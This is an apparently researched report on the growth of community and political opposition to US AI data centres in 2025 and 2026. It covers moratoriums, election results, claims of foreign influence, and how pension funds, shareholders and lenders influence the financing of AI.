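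### How a data centre gets land and power

The industry measures the size of a data centre by the electricity it draws. A big AI campus may need one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is about what a nuclear reactor produces. The developer needs a site, a power supply and environmental permits, usually each from a different authority.

Developers often buy farmland through shell companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may first hear of a project at a public hearing. If zoning already allows data centres on the land, planners usually have to approve any plan that meets the rules. Otherwise the developer must ask the elected board to rezone the land or grant a special permit, and the board can refuse. Residents have the most influence over these board decisions, because board members live among them and face re-election.

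Residents can also sue after losing a vote. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not advertised its hearing properly.

The local electricity company then works out which new lines and power stations the site needs, and the state's utility commission decides who pays for them. Suppose the company spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre and recovers $100 million a year from its customers. If the data centre uses 40% of the electricity and pays 40% of that cost, the other customers pay $60 million a year for equipment they would not have needed, or $60 each if there are a million of them. The commission can prevent this by making the data centre pay the full $100 million a year.

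Voters elect the commissioners in a few states. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Democrats in Georgia won two of the five seats in 2025, after the effect of data centres on electricity bills became a major issue. They won a third in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

State environmental agencies issue permits for water discharge and air pollution from generators. The air permits matter more as developers build their own gas power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. States also offer tax breaks, which legislators can withdraw.

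A moratorium suspends one or more of these approvals while officials write new rules. Some local governments now impose one before any developer arrives, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Santa Fe County in New Mexico paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County in Arkansas paused it until 2031 because its water supply is limited.

### What Data Center Watch counted

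Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months, according to Fortune (2026), and every state except Hawaii had at least one.

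The table also includes figures from Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, and from two news articles, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
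| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April–June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 in 49 states |

The total halved in the second quarter, and the number of affected projects fell from 75 to 45. The number of groups also barely grew, so some of the first-quarter jump may have come from a more thorough search.

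These totals combine blocked projects, which a government has refused or a developer has given up, with delayed projects, which may still open a few months late. The *Q1 2026* summary doesn't give separate figures for the two, but the first report listed $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed about $93 billion.

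The dollar total is also hard to convert into computing power. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $12 billion without its chips and $50 billion with them, so the $130 billion could represent anything from about 3 GW to 11 GW, depending on what each developer included in its announcement.

Some blocked projects move elsewhere, and there seems to be no public figure for how many. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer switched to air cooling and carried on under existing county approvals. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area. Officials expect projects to move in this way. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion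 data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota.

Data Center Watch sells its full reports to readers worried about political risks to projects, so it has a commercial reason to count generously. Its figures help show how widespread the opposition is, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power the country has lost.

### Why most construction has continued

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data centre construction, checked which individual projects local moratoriums would delay. In September it found about 20 GW of planned capacity in places with local restrictions, but only 1.5 GW that faced a delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By October the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, spread over three projects (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). The delayed capacity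 is about 6% of the 38 GW expected to come online in 2027. The estimate excludes a statewide freeze in Texas.

Most moratoriums fail to affect the projects they target because of their timing or scope. If a county stops rezoning land for a year, a project on land it rezoned last year can go ahead, and a project that will need rezoning in 18 months is not delayed. The pause affects only developers who need rezoning during that year.

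SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and the industry, and it has been consistently optimistic about construction. Its count also leaves out projects that developers abandoned after losing a single vote in a place with no moratorium. Data Center Watch includes those projects, which explains part of the large difference between the two counts.

Local opposition threatens projects due after 2027 more than earlier ones. Three-quarters of the 2027 capacity in the 20 largest states was already under construction, so new rules would come too late to stop most of it. Barkin and colleagues expected 62 GW of new American capacity in 2028, most of which developers had not started to build. Texas accounted for nearly 30% of the 2028 total.

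By mid-November SemiAnalysis had lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The reasons were delays to 5.8 GW of American data centres, slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing. Opponents probably caused only some of the delays, since developers are also short of power, workers and equipment.

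### State freezes

Developers can't avoid a statewide freeze by moving to the next county, as they can with a local one. Four states came closest to a general halt in 2026.

| State | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislators passed a moratorium in the spring, and the governor vetoed it | No moratorium, but the incoming governor supports one |
| New York | The governor froze new data centres above 50 MW in July | In force for up to a year |
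| Oregon | The governor stopped projects on state land, then paused air and water permits in October | In force until July 2027 |
| Texas | The governor ordered an audit of grid connections in August and paused environmental permits in September | Permits resumed on 17 November |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a closed paper mill. In New York, large electricity users, including data centres, were asking for more than 12 GW of grid connections when Hochul signed her order. Many people there thought the order was too weak. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stricter, lasting rules was on its way to Hochul in early December.

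Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but that other governors and state legislators were hesitant to follow New York. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, bypassed the legislature by asking the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium. In October, a state senator proposed a three-year halt in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state.

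In Texas, politics seems to have driven the September pause on environmental permits for data centres. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called on him to impose a moratorium. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the pause as the latest of Abbott's escalating efforts to slow data centres before the vote. The pause was also incomplete. The environmental groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after his order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026).

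Abbott lost on 3 November, and two weeks later Texas resumed issuing permits, although the grid operator was not due to finish its audit until December (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The freeze, which SemiAnalysis had called the biggest single risk to its American forecast, lasted eight weeks. The freeze may return, because Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules.

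### The votes of 3 November 2026

Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, and others banned all data centres. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

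Many of the results were lopsided. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. Ruddock reports that all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. But these places aren't typical of the country, because opponents usually start such measures where they expect to win. Some of the Illinois questions were also only advisory.

Candidates for higher office also campaigned on the issue. Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 nominees for governor in states with large construction plans. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted to impose conditions, with little difference between the parties. Besides Hinojosa, the winners who had called for a pause included Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him.

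Voters had many other reasons to choose these candidates, including food prices, corruption and immigration raids. Ruddock warns that statewide races rarely depend on one issue, and before the election Data Center Watch had found "limited evidence" that data centres consistently decide elections. Abbott's defeat is also hard to interpret, because he had moved towards his opponent's position. The elections are better evidence that politicians thought support for data centres was a liability than that it lost anyone a seat.

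### Two bills in Congress

The federal moratorium bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March would turn this local anger into AI policy. Because the bill's safeguards cover more than electricity prices, a developer could not end the halt by paying for a new power line. The bill's export ban would also make it harder for companies to build the same data centres abroad.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in which it was introduced, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If it passed then, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

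In November the Senate instead passed a bill to address electricity costs and help the industry build, which senators from both parties had introduced around the start of October. It would speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the energy costs they create, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Environmental groups disagree about the bill. Some support it because clean energy companies need faster approvals to connect wind and solar farms, while others fear that gas plants and pipelines will benefit too, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

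At the start of December the bill was still not law, and it will lapse if the House does not pass it before the outgoing Congress ends. Even if it lapses, the dispute over electricity bills may lead to similar terms, which would protect households from higher costs and give data centres power sooner.

### Lawsuits, federal pressure and election money

Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, got a data centre that its board had rejected. In September 2025 the board voted four to one against rezoning farmland for a 1.4 GW campus that the developer Related Digital planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued. Michigan law forbids a township from completely excluding a type of land use for which there is a proven need, and the township had no land zoned for data centres. Its officials feared that the case would be expensive and that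 they would probably lose.

They settled in October. The project went ahead, and the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund, and to limit noise and water use. In December the state's utility commission approved the electricity contracts without a full hearing.

If a campus of this size earned $10 billion a year, each month of delay would postpone more than $800 million of revenue, so paying $14 million to start on time makes financial sense for the developer. A small township, though, could spend a large part of its yearly budget on one lawsuit. Developers have used the same tactic elsewhere, and TechRadar reports that some of these lawsuits are succeeding. Communities that write their rules before a developer applies, and allow data centres on some land, are probably safer from this kind of suit.

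The federal government has helped the industry. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to offer federal land, where local zoning has little force. His energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take control of how large users connect to transmission lines, a process that states have mostly overseen. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override those laws.

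The December order said that the proposed law should not override state rules on data centre infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms. The federal government was therefore more willing to override a state's AI safety law than a county's power to refuse a data centre. This may be because Republican officials have rural voters who don't want data centres near them.

The industry also spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and an affiliate, Build American AI, campaigned in Ohio. Ruddock, who is critical of the industry, concludes that it achieved little with the money. The candidates it backed might have done worse without the money, but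 the spending clearly did not win public support for data centres.

### Claims of foreign funding

Trump and other Republicans have suggested that China is behind the opposition. *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blaming "foreign source dark money". House Republicans have asked environmental groups for information about their foreign funding. If voters believed the claim, local officials would find it easier to ignore residents' objections.

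In May, hundreds of people protested against the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Box Elder County, Utah. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, made one of the most specific accusations of foreign influence, saying he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were working for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later admitted he had no such evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

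There is evidence of attempts to influence the debate. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese technology firm for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). In August, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reported that a suspected Chinese bot farm was using about 200 social media accounts for the same purpose. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises Tuquero's findings, quotes Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations: "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success."

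Money from sympathisers is a more serious possibility than bots. Masley (2026) writes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that a billionaire aligned with China's Communist Party funds some small American activist groups, and that these groups helped to block data centres in one or two places. Although Masley has argued that opponents of data centres exaggerate how much water AI uses, he finds the evidence of Chinese influence weak. A few groups and 200 accounts can't explain opposition in 49 states or majorities of 70% in Ohio villages.

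### Why people object, and what that means for AI safety

Opinion turned against data centres quickly. Masley cites two polls by Heatmap, an energy news site. Registered voters were evenly divided on having a data centre built near them in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favour. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

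Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents' concerns were mostly local, including higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. A Pew Research Center survey in January 2026 found similar concerns, with many more Americans saying data centres were bad than good for the environment, household energy costs and the quality of life nearby. Slightly more said they were good than bad for local jobs and tax revenue, although a finished data centre employs few people for its size.

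Fear of AI may still motivate some of these complaints. A resident who fears losing a job to AI may talk about noise at a zoning hearing, because the board can refuse a project over noise but has no authority over the labour market. Anger at technology companies may also make people less willing to tolerate drawbacks they would accept from a car factory. The polls don't show how much these motives matter.

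The shift looks more like norm change than economic damage so far. Supporting data centres has become a political risk in both parties, while the financial cost to the industry has been small compared with the scale of its construction. But attitudes have to last to count as norm change, and these are little more than a year old. Texas resumed its permits as soon as the election was over. If household electricity bills stop rising, or if data centres start to lower them by sharing the cost of the grid, some of the opposition will probably fade.

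The norm also concerns where data centres go and who pays for them, and companies can adapt to that. In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centres need, and Amazon and Google have started to drop non-disclosure agreements. Barkin and colleagues were not very worried about candidates who only wanted to set conditions on data centres, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then build. An extra $1 billion for the grid would add 2% to the cost of a $50 billion campus, and the company could then train any model it likes there.

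Winning lower electricity bills is therefore unlikely to change AI safety policy by itself, and it could make safety campaigning harder. Residents who get them have less reason to keep protesting, and their community gains a financial stake in the data centre. American states gained a similar stake in cigarette sales after the tobacco settlement, because the payments they received came to depend on those sales.

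Delays could affect safety more directly by limiting compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. But a company short of compute can reserve it for its most advanced models and cut back on cheaper services, so the shortage may barely slow development of the systems that safety campaigners fear most. The company can also rent data centres abroad. A long freeze across several large states in 2028 would be harder to work around.

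The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that data centres are only a starting point for people who object to what AI companies are doing. The campaign against data centres has given them local groups, experience with public hearings and politicians who owe them something. The next step would be to ask those politicians for rules on AI itself, such as outside safety tests or legal liability for harm. But people oppose the buildings for many different reasons, and a farmer who wants to protect a well may have no opinion on safety tests.

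The University of Michigan wants to build a data centre in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Some residents object to the laboratory's work as well as to the project's demand for power and water. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, made the township one of his last campaign stops. He said he supported a local moratorium and also wanted federal regulation of the industry.

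## Pension funds, shareholders and lenders that finance AI

Data-centre developers need loans as well as permits, and in 2026 banks began asking about local opposition before lending. Campaigners have also asked pension funds and universities to sell shares in AI companies, and some shareholders have put questions about AI to a vote. These efforts have won very little so far. Lenders became cautious in November 2026, but probably more because they worried about being repaid than because of any campaign.

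### Who pays for AI

A few very large companies pay for most AI computing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'*, reports that the credit-rating firm Moody's expects Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend a combined total of about $785 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. These companies have also signed data-centre leases worth more than $1.2 trillion.

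Technology giants used to pay for data centres with their own cash because they wanted to move quickly, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). The sums are now large enough to strain even their finances. Goldman Sachs expects the largest technology firms to issue $250 billion of debt in 2026 and $420 billion in 2027 (Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). If the debt and spending forecasts cover roughly the same companies, borrowing pays for at most about a third of this year's spending.

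AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sell new shares to venture capital firms, technology companies and other investors. The labs receive the money from these sales, but not from later resales of the shares. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, committed more than $40 billion to stakes in AI companies in 2026, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026).

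Data-centre developers, and companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing power, fund themselves mostly with debt. A developer typically signs a long lease with a technology company and borrows against the future rent. A chipmaker often guarantees the rent and the loans that pay for the chips. The lender therefore cares whether the building opens on time and the tenant keeps paying.

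Local governments sometimes help finance AI. Doña Ana County in New Mexico is issuing bonds for a huge data-centre campus called Project Jupiter, and it owns the site and leases it back to the developers (S&P Global (2026)). Voters there can put pressure on the county by electing different commissioners, which they cannot do with a bank.

| Who spends | Main source of money | What an investor campaign could do |
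|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Profits, plus growing debt | Lower the share price slightly, or win shareholder votes |
| AI labs | Sales of new shares | Persuade investors not to buy |
| Data-centre developers and firms that rent out computing power | Loans and bonds | Make borrowing dearer or impossible |

The developers are the most exposed, and the large technology firms the least. The labs would be exposed only if too few other investors wanted their shares. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project seldom changes anything, because plenty of other investors will. A campaign therefore has its best chance with projects whose profits ordinary investors already doubt.

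### Pension funds and military AI

Many pension funds own small stakes in AI labs without having chosen them. In 2026 the research group Empower and three partner organisations found at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, with money in 32 companies that develop or market generative AI for current or possible military use. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*.

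Pension money usually reaches a private AI lab through a venture capital firm. Suppose a teachers' pension fund commits $100 million to a venture fund, and the venture firm invests 3% of it in an AI lab. The pension fund then has $3 million in the lab, but the venture firm chose the investment, even though such firms usually put in less than 5% of the money themselves. The pension fund can't file a shareholder proposal at a private lab. It also can't easily sell its stake in the venture fund, since these commitments typically last about ten years.

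A pension fund has the most influence when a venture firm is raising its next fund. The study recommends that pension funds make new money conditional on reports about military uses, human rights checks and limits on which companies the firm may back. It also recommends that companies keep civilian and military data apart. A pension fund that makes these demands alone may lose its place to a less demanding investor, because popular venture firms can choose whose money they take. The study argues that losing access to one firm matters less than damage to the whole pension fund's reputation, and that the demands become normal once several funds make them.

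The figure of 182 shows how widely the holdings are spread, but not how much money the labs would lose if the funds pulled out. The broad list of 32 companies includes Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing to allow two military uses of its models. The study praises that refusal but criticises Anthropic's talk of using AI to defeat autocracies. A campaign for funds to sell every holding on the list would treat Anthropic and its less scrupulous competitors alike, so the study's demands for disclosure and conditions make more sense.

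### Palantir, the British pension fund and Yale

Palantir, which makes data and targeting software for the military, is an easier target for a share campaign because its shares are publicly traded. Its chief executive has also boasted that its products bring "violence and death to our enemies". The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that major pension funds in Norway and Switzerland have excluded technology companies that serve the defence industry, such as Palantir.

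In Britain, campaigners have targeted the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), the country's largest private pension fund. In April, *Your pension, Palantir's war machine* (Tucker, 2026) revealed that USS held £45 million of Palantir shares. Jo Grady, who leads the main union for university staff, called on the fund to sell them. USS declined to say whether it had assessed Palantir's human rights record, or whether it would treat the company as it treats makers of cluster munitions.

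The stake is about 0.06% of the £73 billion that USS manages, so selling it would barely affect pensions or Palantir. British funds and banks together had more than £5 billion in the company and had added 16 million shares in the previous year despite the bad publicity. Still, the union has more influence over USS than most campaigners have over an investor, because it nominates three of the fund's trustees.

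Palantir had more to lose from the British government than from pension funds, because losing a government contract would reduce its sales and a fund selling its shares would not. In the same period, ministers were reportedly considering whether to end its National Health Service contract early because of its work for the US government. Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, complained that they seemed to be giving in to "ideologically motivated campaigners". The pension campaign could help by keeping Palantir in the news, but there is no evidence that it influenced the ministers.

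American students have had less success. In November 2025 a student group asked Yale to sell its holdings in Palantir, oil companies and weapons makers. The group objected to Palantir's work for the American immigration agency and the Israeli military. On 7 January 2026 the university's advisory committee on investor responsibility declined to recommend any of the three sales, according to The College Fix's *Yale activists strike out on oil, Israel, and weapons divestment*.

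### What a mass sale would do to Nvidia

Share sales would have little effect even on a company as central to AI as Nvidia. The formula that Berk and van Binsbergen used for polluting companies estimates how much a company's cost of capital rises when some investors refuse to own it. For a single company it needs one more factor, because one share usually fluctuates much more than the whole market. The full version is

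MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²) × (σ_D/σ)²,

where σ_D measures how much the company's shares fluctuate and σ how much the market does. The other symbols mean what they did for fossil fuels: the market's extra yearly return, the company's share of the market's value, the fraction of wealth that refuses to own it, and the correlation with other shares.

Suppose that Nvidia makes up 7% of the American stock market, roughly its share in late 2025. Suppose also that its price typically fluctuates by 40% a year against 16% for the market, and that its correlation with other shares is 0.7. These are round numbers, and the fall in technology shares this autumn will have changed them somewhat. If investors with 2% of all wealth refused to own Nvidia, the formula gives

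6% × 0.07 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.7²) × (0.40/0.16)² ≈ 0.027%.

If investors with 2% of all wealth refused to finance AI, the remaining investors would want a return of 10.027% instead of 10%. On a $10 billion project, that adds $2.7 million a year to the $1 billion investors already wanted. Even 2% is a high estimate, because it is about the share of all socially conscious investing in the United States, and few of those investors avoid AI companies. If investors with a fifth of all wealth refused, the increase would be about 0.33 percentage points, which might change some decisions. No campaign on AI has come close to that share.

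### Voting instead of selling

Shareholders who object to what a company does can sell their shares, or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model. The model assumes that investors care about other people to different degrees, measured by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. An investor with a λ of 0 is selfish, while one with a λ of 0.01 counts a dollar of harm to others as one cent of harm to themselves.

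A company in the model does harm h, which it can avoid by paying a cost d. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company will vote for the change if, roughly,

λ × (h − d) > s × d.

Suppose the company does $3 billion of harm and could avoid it for $1 billion. Paying would leave everyone together $2 billion better off, but a shareholder with a millionth of the company would lose $1,000. Even a shareholder with a λ of 0.0001, who counts a dollar of harm to others as a hundredth of a cent, values the change at $200,000 and votes yes. Each shareholder bears only a tiny part of the cost, while the whole company changes if the vote passes.

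Selling is a much harder choice. The seller gives up a good investment, and selfish investors buy the shares, so the price falls only a little and the company has little reason to change. Only people who care a great deal will sell, and in the model nobody sells unless the most caring investors would be willing to pay most of the clean-up cost themselves.

Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if most shareholders care even slightly about the effects on society, voting produces the best result for society. Selling shares does so only if everybody cares a lot. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better, though it usually doesn't produce the best result either. Selling can also do harm by pushing a company into a change that costs more than the damage it prevents.

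The model assumes that the vote is binding and that everybody knows how much harm the company does, but neither is true of AI. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are advisory. Shareholders also disagree about whether advanced AI will do great harm or great good, so even caring investors may vote to build faster. A clean-up cost of $1 billion is also modest compared with what an AI company might lose by slowing down. The model doesn't cover changes in government policy, although a company that has accepted a costly rule may want its competitors to face the same rule, as some egg producers did.

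### What shareholders have asked AI companies

In 2021 about 20% of environmental and social proposals in the United States won a majority, up from 3% in 2016, but support has since fallen. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, attributes the decline to disappointing results and the political backlash against socially responsible investing. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which vote on behalf of millions of savers, have reduced their support for such proposals.

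In May and early June 2026, shareholders of Amazon, Meta and Alphabet voted on the same proposal from the charity As You Sow and several religious and ethical investors. It asked each company to explain how it would keep its climate promises while AI used much more electricity. All three boards opposed it. Amazon said the proposal won less support than a similar one in 2025. A majority is even harder to win at Meta and Alphabet, where founders and executives hold shares with extra votes.

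Kelly Poole of As You Sow said the percentage mattered less than telling other investors about the risk. Her view is close to the argument for divestment as publicity, and it is hard to test. Companies sometimes change after such campaigns. For example, shareholder pressure helped persuade Netflix to make its directors stand for election every year, but that was a much smaller concession than giving up a source of electricity.

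A second group of proposals is about profits. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle for a vote in 2027. They ask the companies to disclose how much revenue their AI products earn and how much they would need for a competitive return (SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*). Investors who care only about returns have a reason to support these proposals, so they may do better than the climate proposals. If the figures were disappointing, the companies might spend less on data centres.

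Other investors want companies to adopt AI faster. In *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, Dixon, Ryan and colleagues describe several campaigns from early 2026. The investment firm Starboard Value told the travel site TripAdvisor that it was moving too slowly on AI. In March another firm, Irenic, told Snapchat's owner, Snap, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". A month later Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI.

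Snap may have planned the layoffs already, and Dixon and colleagues work for a public relations firm that sells advice to companies facing such investors. But the paper's examples fit the model. These investors ask for higher profits, which every selfish shareholder wants, so managers expect other shareholders to back them, whereas safety campaigners who ask a company to give up profits start without that support.

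### What trustees may lawfully do

University and pension trustees invest other people's money, and the law limits their reasons for selling. *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) sets out the American rules for universities. A sale for moral reasons must be consistent with the university's charitable purpose, which for most secular universities is research and education. The sale's effect on the whole portfolio must also be reasonable in light of that purpose. A useful check is whether the university could lawfully have spent money directly on the same cause.

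Donors have restricted most endowment money to particular uses, such as scholarships, and at Harvard the share is 80%. Universities hold these gifts in trust, so they must manage them solely for those uses. A trustee who sells Palantir shares partly to support human rights in Gaza breaks this rule, even if the endowment loses nothing. The rules for unrestricted money are looser, and a very small sale might be defensible.

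Trustees who break the rules may have to repay the endowment's losses themselves. Most universities hold only a small stake in any one company, so the loss from selling it would probably be small too, and trustees who cite their legal duties may sometimes be looking for a polite way to refuse. But universities now invest mostly through outside managers and pooled funds, so removing even a small holding can mean moving to a more expensive fund.

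There are two possible ways around the rules. First, a university might argue that selling protects its reputation, or ends a disruptive protest more cheaply than calling the police. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that this argument has some legal basis, but note that selling also offends people on the other side and encourages other groups to make their own demands. The second is an exception for companies whose conduct is morally abhorrent, which they think could be lawful if government actions had already established a clear public policy against that conduct.

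That exception doesn't help much with AI, because the US government is one of Palantir's main customers and has not banned the development of powerful models. A campaign that hopes university share sales will lead to a law would first need government action to make those sales clearly lawful. Funds that exclude cluster munitions could cite the treaty banning them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might give funds similar grounds to exclude AI companies.

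The law is more flexible in some other places. The Law Commission, which advises on English law, concluded in 2014 that pension trustees may act on a moral concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. USS could probably sell 0.06% of its assets without risking such harm, but the union would still have to show that members agree, perhaps with a survey.

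The Business and Human Rights Centre argues that trustees do not have to choose between their duties and their members' values, because lawsuits, sanctions and scandals make military AI a bad long-term investment. If that is correct, trustees can sell shares in military AI companies for financial reasons alone, which the American rules allow. But the Centre concedes that these shares have recently done well, so trustees would need to explain why they expect this to change.

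### Local opposition in banks' credit checks

By August 2026, lenders to data centres had started to treat local opposition as a financial risk. Banks were still keen to lend, but Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026) reports that bankers were studying residents' concerns first and favouring states that welcomed data centres. Karen Fang, who runs infrastructure finance at Bank of America, said she looks for permits, approvals and the support of people who will live nearby.

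Banks usually begin talks at least a year before construction, so a project that fails wastes months of their work. They also protect themselves in their contracts. The developer CyrusOne, for example, can use its $9.7 billion credit line for new construction only when it has all the permits and leases. In a deal like this, residents who block a permit also block the loan, without speaking to the bank. Builders must also prove they are meeting the loan's conditions each time they draw money, so problems during construction can stop the funding.

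Opposition can end a project before any bank is involved. The developer QTS abandoned its part of the Digital Gateway in Virginia without ever having asked lenders to finance it. Elsewhere, banks have worked on contested projects. JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley managed a $12.3 billion bond sale for a Meta project in El Paso, Texas, despite some residents' objections. Bank of America advises the developer of the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that the township board tried to reject.

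Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, also concluded at the end of August that community opposition was not slowing the big banks but was making them rethink how they managed risk. New York's data center freeze stopped new projects but did not affect the loans and bonds already paying for construction elsewhere, according to Pape (2026), in *New York's data center freeze misses the credit markets*.

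Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted by Lichtenberg, wrote that lenders and developers must now assess opposition the way they assess "land, power, or labor". They found that opposition grows faster than project size. The gigawatt campuses that AI companies want are therefore riskier to finance than ordinary data centres of 5 to 10 MW. The analysts did not expect a national moratorium, because it would weaken the United States against China.

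Meanwhile, federal regulators made borrowing easier for developers, who can bundle the rent from data centres into bonds and sell them to investors. The newsletter *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exempted these bonds from several rules, including one that makes the seller keep part of the risk. Hunter (2026), in *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build*, noted that this came as local governments were restricting construction.

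### Why lenders pulled back in November

By 9 November some banks that had competed for AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic. Reuters found several causes in quick succession. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which raised fears of stricter rules for data centres. Two days later a sharp fall in technology shares wiped $2.5 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies.

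Lenders were already cautious before both the election and the market fall, though the dates can't separate the effects of those two events. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) reported a week before the election that lenders had become more selective because of doubts about data centres as an investment and opposition to building them. In October, the computing firm Nebius had also dropped plans to sell high-risk bonds.

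Some of the reluctance came from limits on how much lenders lend to one industry, rather than from news. Many lenders were close to those limits. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centres reached $29 billion, or 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier. A lawyer who arranges such deals told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full".

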